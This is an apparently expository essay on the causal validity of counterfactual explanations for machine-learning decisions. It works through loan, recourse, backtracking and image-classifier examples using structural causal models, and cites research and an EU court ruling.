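# Causal representation learning and the counterfactual validity of explanations for machine-learning decisions

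## What a counterfactual explanation claims and how causal models are used to judge it

A counterfactual explanation states how a single decision by a machine-learning model would have differed if something about the case had been different. Banks, employers and hospitals use such models to score people, and the larger models contain millions of internal values that no applicant or patient could interpret. A counterfactual explanation omits those values and describes only how the output depends on the facts of the case. Whether that description is true is a causal question, and the tools for answering it come from causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of changing things rather than observing them.

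A counterfactual explanation claims that if some variable X had been different, the decision would have changed. For example, a bank whose model rejects a loan applicant earning £30,000 a year might explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Checking this claim requires three things. The first is a variable X, here annual income, that could have taken another value. The second, which causes most of the difficulty, is an account of what else would have changed with it, since people who earn more also tend to save more. The third is knowledge of what the model would have returned for the altered applicant.

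Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, set the pattern for counterfactual explanations, using a loan decision as their example. With the European Union's data-protection law in mind, they wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. In their definition, an explanation states that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values "and all other variables had remained constant". To find the other values, a computer searches for the input x′ closest to the real input x that yields the desired output y′. It minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, d measures distance between inputs, and the weight λ grows until f(x′) is near enough to y′.

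One approach is to hold everything constant except the variable being changed. Wachter and colleagues concede that this treats the variables as independent of one another, an assumption they call naive, but they also defend it. If the bank had mistyped an applicant's income, the right counterfactual would correct that number and leave the rest alone. Changing only the income may well be wrong for an applicant considering a better-paid job.

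### Structural causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one for each variable, of the form Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ). Each equation computes Xᵢ from its direct causes, PAᵢ (its "parents"), and a noise term, Uᵢ, which represents everything else that affects Xᵢ. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) defines SCMs with noise terms that are independent of each other, because dependence between two of them would imply a common cause that the model omits. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The descendants of X are the variables reached by following arrows forward from X.

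An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes. Its descendants may then change, while everything else stays the same. For example, if an applicant's savings depend on salary, a pay rise changes the savings, but a £10,000 cash gift raises the savings without changing the salary.

An SCM makes it possible to calculate a counterfactual. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) defines the value Y would have had for an individual, had X been x, as the solution for Y for that same individual after the equations are altered to set X to x. The standard procedure has three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates them with a match, oxygen and a fire. The loan example can also illustrate them, using invented numbers.

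Let I be income and S savings, both in thousands of pounds, and suppose their true relationship is S = 0.2·I + U, where the noise U averages zero across the population. The bank's model approves a loan when I + 5·S is at least 65. The applicant has I = 30 and S = 4, which gives a score of 50, so the loan is denied.

1. Abduction: infer the noise from the observed case. An income of 30 gives savings of 6 before noise. The applicant has 4, so U = −2. This is someone who puts aside £2,000 less than their income would suggest.
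2. Action: make the change. Strike out whatever equation determined income and write I = 45.
3. Prediction: recompute, with the noise as inferred. Savings become 9 − 2 = 7, the total becomes 45 + 35 = 80, and the model approves.

So the bank's sentence holds up, but £45,000 is more than the applicant needed. When savings follow income, the total is I + 5(0.2·I − 2), or 2·I − 10, and it reaches 65 at an income of £37,500. When savings stay frozen at £4,000, as in the definition of Wachter and colleagues, it takes the full £45,000. The applicant and the bank's model are the same in both calculations, and the gap of £7,500 comes entirely from the assumption about savings. (A third reading, the backtracking counterfactual, keeps every equation in force and traces the higher income back to different starting conditions.)

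The first step makes the answer specific to this applicant. Someone who skipped it and used the average noise of zero would wrongly conclude that £32,500 was enough. On £32,500, this applicant would have had £4,500 saved and a total of 55, and the model would still have rejected the application.

Suppose instead that income has no effect on savings, and that the two are correlated only because both rise with age. A pay rise then leaves the applicant's savings at £4,000, and the applicant needs £45,000 after all. Yet records of income and savings could look the same as if income did affect savings. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates across European countries reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and data on the two quantities alone fit all three explanations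 equally well.

A counterfactual explanation has counterfactual validity when it is true of the model and stays true under every causal account that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions. If only these two accounts fit the bank's evidence and assumptions, then "£45,000 would have been enough" is valid because it is true under both. "£40,000 would have been enough" is true under only one, so the bank can't justify asserting it, even though it might be correct.

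### Three levels of evidence

No amount of additional data of the same kind would help the bank. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

| Level | Notation | The question, for the loan |
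|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y \| x) | Do people who earn £45,000 have more savings? |
| Intervention | P(y \| do(x)) | If everyone's income became £45,000, what would people save on average? |
| Counterfactual | P(yₓ \| x′, y′) | This applicant earned £30,000 and had £4,000. What would they have had on £45,000? |

Because of confounding, the effect of an intervention cannot generally be inferred from observed associations alone. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an invented population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone were given the drug, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one were. The drug appears beneficial in the records because doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population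 only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure. Most of them would have survived without the drug, which is fatal to patients who lack the resistance.

An experiment would have revealed that, but a second example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows that even experiments can't answer some counterfactual questions. A fair coin decides who gets a treatment, and a second fair coin, U, helps determine who survives. In the first world, the treatment does nothing, and patients survive if U = 1. In the second, treated patients survive if U = 1 and untreated patients survive if U = 0. Half of each group survives in both worlds, so neither the records nor a perfect randomised trial can distinguish them. A patient who had the treatment and died must have had U = 0 in either world. Without the treatment, that patient would have died in the first world and survived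 in the second. The trial can't show which outcome is correct, and it can't be repeated on a patient who has died.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that examples like this are typical. If we draw an SCM at random from any smooth distribution, the probability is zero that a lower level determines everything on the level above. There are exceptions, such as when Y simply copies X, where experiments do determine the counterfactuals. Causal conclusions are still possible, but they need assumptions in addition to the data, such as a causal graph or a restriction on the form of the equations, and an explanation can't be judged unless it states those assumptions.

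### When the variables are not given

The loan example was easier because its data had labelled columns for income and savings, while a photograph has only pixels. Wachter and colleagues observe that, for images, searching for the nearest input with a different output is the same search that produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for people to see that flip a classifier's answer. The altered image usually falls slightly outside the range of real photographs. It is close to useless as an explanation because no change in the photographed scene would have produced it.

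Searching over larger features of the image does not automatically fix this. Suppose a classifier that labels photographs of boats is trained on pictures in which nearly every boat is on water. The amount of blue in the lower half of the picture will then predict the label very well. It is a correlational feature, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the data but may not match anything one could intervene on. There could have been less blue because the boat was on a trailer in a car park, the sky was overcast, or the photographer used a different camera setting. Each of these changes the rest of the picture differently, and the classifier might keep its answer in one case and change it in another. The surface under the boat, by contrast, is a causal variable, an underlying factor that someone can change and that affects other factors or the image. "Had the boat been on tarmac" therefore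 describes a definite change. The classifier might mislabel that picture, because, as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, vision systems can fail badly when a familiar object appears in a setting where the training pictures rarely showed it.

The mixing function is the unknown process that turns causal variables into pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues write it as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where the S's are causal variables and X is the raw observation. In their example, a robotic finger moves and an object falls, which changes a great many pixels but only a couple of causal variables. Causal inference had mostly started from variables that were already chosen. Their paper set out the programme of causal representation learning (CRL), which is to learn the causal variables from raw data, and often the causal graph among them as well. Magliacane's lectures, *Causal Representation Learning* (2026), treat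 these as two tasks, finding the variables and then finding the arrows between them. For the first task, an encoder network maps the observation to a short list of candidate variables, and a decoder network rebuilds the observation from that list.

A list of learned variables can reconstruct the data well and still be wrong. If all the data come from one unchanging source, infinitely many different lists fit them equally well. This is why identifiability matters. It means that the available data and assumptions leave only one answer, apart from a stated set of harmless differences. According to Magliacane, the usual differences are that the learned variables may come in a different order and that each may be rescaled or otherwise transformed on its own. The remaining answers form an equivalence class, which the evidence cannot narrow further. If a learned variable tracks an object's speed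 in unusual units, changing it still changes the speed. But if it tracks a blend of speed and distance, any counterfactual built on it changes both at once, and the explanation gives the wrong cause. Proofs of identifiability generally need data from several conditions, such as different interventions.

### The world and the model

Every example so far has involved two causal systems, which explanations often confuse. The first is the part of the world that produced the input, where income may raise savings and a boat may float or stand on a trailer. The second is the computation that turns the input into a decision. A feature can affect one without affecting the other. Water does not make a thing a boat, but if the classifier relies on blue pixels, the water in the picture is among the causes of its output. Wachter and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare a model to a person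 with beliefs. If someone trusts an acquaintance because the acquaintance is a Capricorn, then "if you were not a Capricorn, they would not trust you" is true, whether or not star signs affect trustworthiness.

The part of a counterfactual about the model is also easier to test than the part about the world. Nobody can rerun the applicant's past with a higher salary, so the part about the world rests on an SCM and its assumptions. But anyone with access to the model can run it again on an altered input, with any randomness in the computation held fixed. What happens inside the model is harder to establish, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Pearl's three levels there too. If an internal pattern in a language model predicts that it will refuse a request, that is an association. If overwriting the pattern changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence about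 an intervention. Neither kind of evidence answers the counterfactual question of what would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it answered.

An early result from Wachter and colleagues illustrates the difference between a counterfactual about a model and one about a person's life. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance-exam score, and then searched for counterfactuals. For one black student, the search found that the network would have predicted an average grade had the student been white with an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28. This claim about the network is easy to check, and it is damning because it means the prediction for this student depends on race. (A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part.) The counterfactual has much less support as a claim about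 the student's life. Had the student been white, their schooling might have been different, and so might the earlier grades and exam score that the search started from.

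## Deciding which what-if question the explanation answers

A rejected loan applicant can ask three counterfactual questions about the decision, and the answers can differ. The first is which figures close to the applicant's own the model would have accepted. The second is what the applicant could do to win approval, counting all the effects of doing it. The third is what the applicant's finances would most likely have been if the model had approved the loan, given how salaries and savings normally go together.

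Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give an example in *Algorithmic Recourse*, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. The bank's model approves a loan when salary + 5 × balance is at least 225. The applicant has a salary of 75 and a balance of 25, for a score of 200, so the model rejects the application. People in this population save roughly 30% of their salary, so balance = 0.3 × salary + noise. For this applicant, 30% of salary is 22.5, so the noise is 2.5. Nothing else in the example influences salary.

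### Three formulas and their answers

Let x be the applicant's actual input, h the bank's model and y* an approval. The function F computes the inputs from the noise terms u, one for salary and one for balance, so x = F(u).

The nearest-input question is the one behind the search of Wachter and colleagues. With the desired decision as a strict condition, the computer must

minimise d(x′, x) subject to h(x′) = y*,

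where d is a distance between inputs. F does not appear, so the search needs no causal knowledge. If only the salary may change, it has to reach 100. If only the balance may change, it has to reach 30. If both may change and d is ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest approved input has a salary of 76.0 and a balance of 29.8. Nearly all of the change falls on the balance because the model gives it five times the weight.

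The interventional question looks for an action:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(F_A(u)) = y*.

Here F_A is F after the intervention A, with the noise terms unchanged. For this applicant, a salary of s gives a balance of 0.3·s + 2.5 and a total of 2.5·s + 12.5. The total reaches 225 when s is 85, at which point the balance has risen to 28. If the applicant raises the balance instead, it must still reach 30, because extra savings do not raise salary. Karimi and colleagues measure effort by dividing each change by the range of that variable, and on that measure 10 more in salary takes about half as much effort as 5 more in the bank.

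A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the starting conditions:

minimise d(u′, u) subject to h(F(u′)) = y*.

In terms of the noise, the applicant's total is 2.5 × (salary noise) + 5 × (balance noise). Raising the salary noise by 2 and the balance noise by 4 adds the missing 25 with the smallest sum of squared changes. The salary is then 77 and the balance is 0.3 × 77 + 6.5, or 29.6.

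This last formula is a special case of the definition in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022). In the general definition, the user supplies a probability P_B(u* | u) for each alternative set of starting conditions u*, given the actual conditions u. Conditioning on the supposed fact, here an approval, then gives a distribution of alternative applicants. If P_B is proportional to exp(−d(u*, u)), the minimisation finds the most probable one.

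Backtracking and intervention give the same answer when the changed variable has no causes in the model, as Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*. For example, "Had the salary been 85" gives a balance of 28 on both readings. The two readings differ for "Had the balance been 30". An intervention, such as a gift of 5, leaves the salary at 75. On the backtracking reading, the salary rises too, because a higher balance is partly a sign of a higher salary.

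### How the choice of distance changes the answer

All of these minimisations require a decision about what counts as a small change. The backtracking answer, a salary of 77 and a balance of 29.6, is calculated by treating a shift of 1 in salary as equal to a shift of 1 in saving habits (the savings noise). But in the data that Karimi and colleagues simulate, the salary term has a standard deviation of about 31.6 and the savings noise only 2.5. A rise of 2 in salary is therefore trivial, while a rise of 4 in the savings noise would make this applicant quite an unusual saver. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of its term before squaring changes the answer to a salary of 84.8 and a balance of 28.0.

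| Question | Salary | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual applicant | 75 | 25 |
| Nearest input, salary alone | 100 | 25 |
| Nearest input, balance alone | 75 | 30 |
| Nearest input, both free, straight-line distance | 76.0 | 29.8 |
| Intervention on salary | 85 | 28 |
| Backtracking, equal weights | 77 | 29.6 |
| Backtracking, changes divided by their spread | 84.8 | 28.0 |

The rescaled backtracking answer is close to the interventional one, but for a different reason. The intervention gives 85 because the search changed the salary and let the balance follow. Backtracking gives 84.8 because salaries vary a lot and saving habits vary little, so a higher salary is the most likely way this applicant could have qualified for approval. If salaries had varied less than saving habits, the two answers would have differed again.

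Nearest-input searches also depend on the choice of distance. When both inputs can change, dividing each change by the spread of that input moves the answer from 76.0 and 29.8 to 82.3 and 28.5. For backtracking, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest sensible properties, such as that the actual starting conditions should be the most probable ones, but many distances have those properties, so the user still has to choose. Anyone who gives a backtracking explanation should therefore report both the distance and the equations, since a reader needs both to check the claim.

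### Auditing a model

An auditor who wants to know how the model treats different inputs should use the nearest-input question or change one input at a time. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) argue in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that explanations for an audit must be as faithful to the model as possible, while advice must also take into account what a person can do and what effects those actions will have.

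An audit can use a salary of 75 and a balance of 30 even if few people have that combination, because no causal assumption about salaries could make the model's output for those figures wrong. An audit can also use changes that no applicant could make. For example, Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual about the law student's race is useful for an audit, though nobody would offer it as advice.

### Advising the applicant

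Researchers call the actions that would reverse an unfavourable decision *algorithmic recourse*. Nearest-input explanations are poor guides to it. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the listed variables is generally guaranteed to produce the promised input only if those variables have no causal descendants. In the loan example, the error wastes effort, because the applicant aims for a salary of 100 when 85 would have been enough. In their second example, which concerns a team choosing where to grow rice, the recommended action might not help. A model of crop yield might predict a better harvest at a higher site if everything else stayed equal, but temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the predicted yield at the real higher site might not improve.

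Karimi and colleagues compared the effort required by nearest-input and interventional advice, using a German dataset of credit applicants. They fitted linear equations in which age and gender affect the amount borrowed, which in turn affects the repayment period. One 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model rated him a bad risk. Under the nearest-input method, the advice was to wait six years. Under the interventional method, it was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which under the fitted equations would also shorten the loan to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 such applicants, the nearest-input advice required on average 39% more effort than the interventional advice when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

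Those percentages measure the reduction in effort but are weak evidence that it is real. Karimi and colleagues also prove that the interventional search's best action never takes more effort than one taken from a nearest-input explanation, so the comparison could not have favored the nearest-input explanation. The downstream effects were calculated from the fitted equations, since no applicant followed the advice and reapplied.

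Good advice also has to specify the action precisely, because "raise your balance" can describe more than one. If the applicant borrows from family and keeps saving as before, the loan adds to the usual savings. Karimi and colleagues treat this as an additive intervention, which leaves the equation for the balance in place, unlike an intervention that fixes the balance at a chosen figure. Some variables can change only through their causes. An applicant can't set a credit score directly, but can pay off a debt and wait for the score to rise. Advice to raise income is ambiguous too. *Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) notes that a promotion raises income while time in the job keeps growing, whereas a move to a new employer raises income and resets that time to zero. A model that gives higher scores for longer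 service might approve the applicant who was promoted and reject the one who changed employers.

The main argument against the interventional question is that answering it requires causal equations, which are rarely known. Pawelczyk and colleagues avoid them by training a generative model, a network that learns to produce realistic applicants, and using it to predict how the other features shift when one changes. The lender doesn't have to write down a causal graph, but the network learns the shifts from correlations, so it could predict an increase in savings that a pay rise would not cause.

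Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, are more cautious. They assume that the causal graph is known but the equations are not, and they don't offer a definite answer for the individual. Their *sufficiency score* is the probability that a rejected applicant with certain attributes would have been approved if one attribute had been different. For one applicant, changing the purpose of the loan to furniture had a score of 28%. Historical data determine the score under some conditions and otherwise only bound it. A probability is less satisfying than "you need 85", but it accurately reflects what the lender knows.

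### Describing a plausible alternative case

Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for people who want to understand or contest a decision and may have no interest in acting, but they agree that interventions are right for recourse. An intervention sets the balance to 30 regardless of its usual causes. Backtracking preserves all the usual regularities, so its alternatives tend to resemble cases in the model's training data. Kladny and colleagues found this with handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are also brighter. Raising the brightness by intervention produced a bright, thin digit unlike the originals, while backtracking also made the stroke thicker.

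The other argument is that backtracking needs less causal knowledge. Two causal models can have different arrows and still compute the same inputs from the same noise terms, and von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that such models always give the same backtracking answers. In the loan example, suppose an analyst wrongly believed that balance influences salary and fitted that equation by linear regression. In the analyst's model, a pay rise no longer increases savings, so the interventional answer goes from 85 back to 100. The rescaled backtracking answer stays at 84.8 and 28.0, because with linear equations the rescaled distance depends only on how much salary and balance vary and how strongly they correlate. Because the backtracking answer is the same under both models, it comes much closer to counterfactual validity.

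This protection is fragile, however. With equal weights instead of the rescaled ones, reversing the arrow changes the backtracking answer from a salary of 77 to about 84.8. Kladny and colleagues ran a similar check on their digits. Stroke thickness has no causes in the correct graph, so the answer to "had the stroke been thicker" should not depend on the distance, and with that graph it did not. When they trained the equations with the arrow reversed, the answer changed with the distance and violated the causal relationship in the data.

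Because backtracking is insensitive to the arrows in the causal graph, it is also a weak basis for advice. The search may find that an approved version of the applicant would have had a balance of 29.6, but it doesn't consider who could make that change or what it would take. Here a raise of 2 and a gift of 4 would produce that balance, but in other cases the change is to something nobody can alter.

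Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, try to get the benefits of several methods at once. Their method, BRACE, will

minimise d_X(x, x′) + λ·d_U(u, u′) subject to h(x′) = y*,

where d_X compares the inputs, d_U compares the noise terms and x′ = F(u′). When λ is zero, this is the nearest-input search. As λ grows, it approaches pure backtracking. They also prove that if the noise can be recovered exactly from the inputs, the interventional answer is always among the possible backtracking answers. In the loan example, a salary of 85 with a balance of 28 is what the original equations produce if the salary noise rises by 10 and the savings noise stays put. And BRACE avoids a practical difficulty with interventions, where the computer may have to consider every subset of variables that a person could act on, and the number of subsets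 doubles with each new variable.

Fatemi and colleagues tested the idea on the German credit data. One applicant, a 24-year-old woman, wanted to borrow $4,308 over 48 months, and the model rated her high-risk.

| Method | Age | Amount | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original application | 24 | $4,308 | 48 |
| Nearest input | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| Intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 |
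| Pure backtracking | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 |

Fatemi and colleagues prefer the BRACE answer because it raises the loan applicant's monthly payment by only 25%, from about $90 to $112, while the first two methods raise it by 46%. The comparison favours BRACE less than it appears to, because pure backtracking gives a lower payment of about $76, although it also makes her three years older. The interventional method also had to shorten the repayment period directly, which Karimi and colleagues had ruled out in their own experiment on this dataset, so under their restriction it would have had to give different advice. Fatemi and colleagues used only simple models, so the table shows how the questions differ but doesn't establish which method gives better explanations.

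### When the decision changes and the outcome does not

Even an accurate interventional answer can be bad advice. The loan example contains a salary, a balance and a decision, but no variable for whether the applicant would repay. König and colleagues based their objection on this omission. In their example, an insurer predicts how risky a car is to insure. Two useful inputs are whether the owner drives it, which affects the risk, and whether it is a minivan, which doesn't. The minivan input is useful because defensive drivers tend to choose minivans and the insurer can't observe defensiveness. A reckless driver who buys a minivan lowers the predicted risk but has as many accidents as before.

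The advice may then stop working. As more drivers buy minivans for the discount, a minivan becomes a weaker sign of careful driving. When the insurer refits its model on the new data, the model gives the minivan less weight, and drivers who followed the advice may lose the discount they were promised.

Knowing only how the inputs affect one another does not solve this. *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP* (Dasgupta, 2025) describes an early version of a system that finds a sequence of steps and respects causal rules between features. In an example from census data, the system reached a predicted income above $50,000 by changing an unmarried man into a husband and increasing his capital gain. It correctly updated his marital status to match, but it had no rule about whether marriage raises income.

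König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the true outcome. This requires the equation for the outcome, which the lender usually lacks. Without it, they suggest recommending actions only on causes of the outcome, for which a causal graph may be enough. Under strong assumptions, including a model that predicts the outcome perfectly, they prove that such actions improve both the outcome and the prediction. But if the lender has a fixed number of loans to give, it can raise the threshold as applicants improve, and some who follow good advice will still be refused.

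In a later paper, *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), König, Fokkema and colleagues analyse when recommendations remain valid after people act on them and the model is refitted as a result. They find that a recommendation can become invalid if it involves changing variables that do not cause the outcome, or even if such variables only influence which action is recommended. They therefore warn against both standard counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse, and favour recommending changes only to causes of the outcome.

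One could reply that an explanation should be faithful to the model, so if the model rewards minivans, the explanation should show that. König and colleagues accept this for audits. They suggest that institutions give the full account to anyone who requests it, but promise to honour only the advice that improves the outcome. That seems right, provided that the institution says whether it is giving the full account or the advice it will honour.

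### What readers take the statement to mean

Most people who receive a counterfactual explanation will not ask which question it answers. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people mistake a statement about a model for one about the world. They asked 93 adults in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. A control group of 30 was told nothing about AI. Another 31 were told that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for each of nine features, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

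Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each feature went with a higher salary, and whether they would recommend that Tom change it in the hope of earning more. The second rating was the measure of causal belief. People who saw explanations gave significantly higher recommendation ratings than either of the other groups (p < .001 for both), while the prediction alone made no significant difference (p = .74). Compared with the prediction alone, the explanations did not significantly change how well people thought the features predicted salary (p = .36). So participants became more willing to tell Tom to buy a plant, and not simply because they now thought plants were better predictors of salary.

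The overall effect was small, and it was not significant for education and employment sector, which people already believed to affect pay. Tešić and Hahn therefore ran a larger experiment with 271 people, half of whom also read a note that correlation does not imply causation. For those who saw explanations, the note added that these were also about correlations. The original effect appeared again, and the note reduced it (p = .01), leaving no significant difference from people who had seen only the prediction.

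This is decent evidence that the confusion happens and that a plain warning helps. It is weaker evidence against counterfactual explanations in particular, because no group saw another kind of explanation. A list of the features that mattered most might have misled people just as much. Both experiments also covered a single topic, and participants gave advice immediately after the explanation.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) compared counterfactual explanations, of the form "if you had asked for less", with causal ones, of the form "because you asked for a lot". The topics were drinking and driving, which most people know about, and chemical safety, which most do not. The four experiments had 731 participants in total, according to Celar's (2023) thesis on the same work, *Explanations and Familiarity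 in XAI*. When people made their own decisions with the system's help, they tended to find counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones and decided more accurately with them, but only if the system's decisions were correct.

How much people like these explanations does not reliably show how well they understand the model. Byrne (2024), in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, reports that people's preferences do not fully match how accurately they can predict the model's decisions. Neither line of work measured what participants came to believe about alcohol or chemicals, so the experiments by Tešić and Hahn are still the more direct test of whether readers mistake facts about the model for facts about the world.

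The wording of a question can also affect which what-if readers consider. In psychological experiments that von Kügelgen and colleagues review, people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined change, and mostly did not when asked about its effects. Readers are therefore more likely to backtrack when asked "What would have to have been different for you to have a balance of 30?" than when asked "What would happen if you had a balance of 30?"

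### What European law asks for

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people may demand to know about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit too poor. EU data-protection law entitles people in that position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

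The Court held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to turn the person's data into the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Court said it could be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have led to a different result. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

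The judgment comes close to endorsing the kind of explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed with the same law in mind. The right covers what the model would have done with other data, so it is a right to an explanation and not to advice. The judgment does not settle whether the rest of the data should stay fixed or change too when one item varies. For the applicant with a salary of 75, a lender could truthfully say that its model would have approved a salary of 100 with the same balance. If it said 85 instead, it would also be making a claim about how a higher salary would affect the applicant's savings.

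## Checking whether the chosen features settle the answer

If a lender's model ignored savings, the lender could tell an applicant what salary would have been enough for approval without knowing how savings depend on salary, because savings could not affect the decision. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) generalizes this observation into a test that identifies which features a classifier can use if observed data are to settle the answer to a given what-if question.

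The main example is a classifier that predicts whether people would call a photographed face attractive. Each photograph is labelled for smiling (S), high cheekbones (C) and gender (F). Researchers call such human-readable features *concepts*. Smiling affects the cheekbones. The question is whether the classifier would still have predicted "attractive" if a particular smiling person had not smiled.

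A full causal account of this situation has three parts. An SCM produces the features, a mixing function turns them and any unlabelled factors into an image, and a classifier makes the prediction. Hwang and colleagues group these accounts into classes by what the classifier takes as input. One class contains every account whose classifier takes pixels, and another contains every account whose classifier takes S, C and F. A class is *causally interpretable* for a question if all its members that agree on the observed data also give the same answer. In symbols, for any two members M₁ and M₂,

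if P₁(V, X, Ŷ) = P₂(V, X, Ŷ), then Q₁ = Q₂,

where V is the set of features, X the image and Ŷ the prediction. The question Q is P(Ŷ_w′ | x), the probability of a prediction had the features W taken the values w′, given the image x that the classifier actually received.

Causal interpretability is close to counterfactual validity, because if every account in a class gives the same answer and the true account is among them, that answer must be true. But causal interpretability is a property of the whole class, and a single statement can be counterfactually valid even if the class is not causally interpretable.

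### Two accounts of the same smile

Suppose the classifier takes the labelled features and predicts "attractive" for anyone who smiles or has high cheekbones. For a smiling person with high cheekbones, removing the smile would change the prediction only if the cheekbones were then no longer high.

In the data, 60% of people who are smiling have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of people who are not. At least two accounts fit these figures.

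In account A, two unrelated noise terms determine whether the cheekbones are high. One applies when the person is not smiling and makes them high 30% of the time, and the other applies when the person is smiling and makes them high 60% of the time.

In account B, C = N or (S and M). People with N, who make up 30% of the population, have high cheekbones whatever their expression. M, which 3/7 of people have independently of N, gives them high cheekbones only when they smile. The share of smiling people with high cheekbones is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

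The two accounts differ at the abduction step. In A, high cheekbones on a smiling face reveal only the noise term for smiling, so the chance that they would have been high without the smile is still 30%. In B, high cheekbones on a smiling face are evidence of N. Of the 60% of smiling people who have high cheekbones, half have N, so the chance is 50%.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones among people not smiling | 30% | 30% |
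| High cheekbones among people smiling | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that this person is still "attractive" without the smile | 30% | 50% |

Hwang and colleagues write the second equation differently but get the same two answers. (An earlier technical report by Hwang and colleagues prints 20% for the first account, but the probabilities it states give 30%, which is the figure in the later version.)

Knowing the classifier's code would not help, because the classifier is identical in both accounts. An experiment that told randomly chosen people to smile would not help either, because both accounts predict the same 30% and 60%. If we assume that smiling never lowers anyone's cheekbones, the answer must be 50%, because everyone who has high cheekbones without a smile also has them with one. Without that assumption, the answer can be anything from 0 to 50%, and it is 0 if nobody has high cheekbones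 both at rest and when smiling.

Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, recommend such ranges when the data do not determine a single answer. Their *optimal bounds* are the lowest and highest values among all SCMs that fit both the data and the causal graph. A range can still support a useful explanation. Here we can validly say that, without the smile, the prediction would have been at least as likely to change as to stay the same.

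Some questions about this classifier still have definite answers. If an unsmiling person had smiled, the classifier would have predicted "attractive" whatever happened to the cheekbones, because a smile is enough for that prediction. This statement is counterfactually valid even though the class fails the test for questions about smiling. When a class fails the test, there is no general guarantee, so each statement needs its own argument.

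The loan example also fails the test. It gave a definite answer only because its equation for savings was linear with added noise, so the noise could be calculated exactly from one applicant's figures. But the accounts that Hwang and colleagues consider can have equations of any form.

### Why editing the picture is not enough

Hwang and colleagues prove that the class of classifiers on raw pixels is not causally interpretable for any question about the features, whatever the causal graph. Suppose, for example, that everyone who smiles in the training photographs is at a party and nobody else is. One classifier responds to the smile and another to the balloons in the background. They agree on every photograph in the data. But if a party guest had kept a straight face, the balloons would still have been there, so the second classifier would still have predicted "attractive" while the first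 would not. (In the example that Hwang and colleagues use, the noise term behind the smile plays the part of the balloons.)

An obvious objection is that anyone with access to the classifier can erase the smile in a photo editor and run the classifier again. That would indeed distinguish the smile classifier from the balloon classifier, and it is good evidence of how a classifier responds to the edited picture. But the original question concerns the picture that the camera would have taken had the person not smiled. The proof separates these two issues:

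P(Ŷ_w′ = y, X = x) = Σ_x′ P(Ŷ_x′ = y) · P(X_w′ = x′, X = x).

The first factor on the right is the classifier's response to an image x′, which anyone can find by running the classifier on x′. The second is the probability that the actual image is x and that the changed features would have produced x′. The data do not determine this probability. For example, someone who erases a smile must decide whether to lower the cheekbones as well, and accounts A and B differ on how often that would be right.

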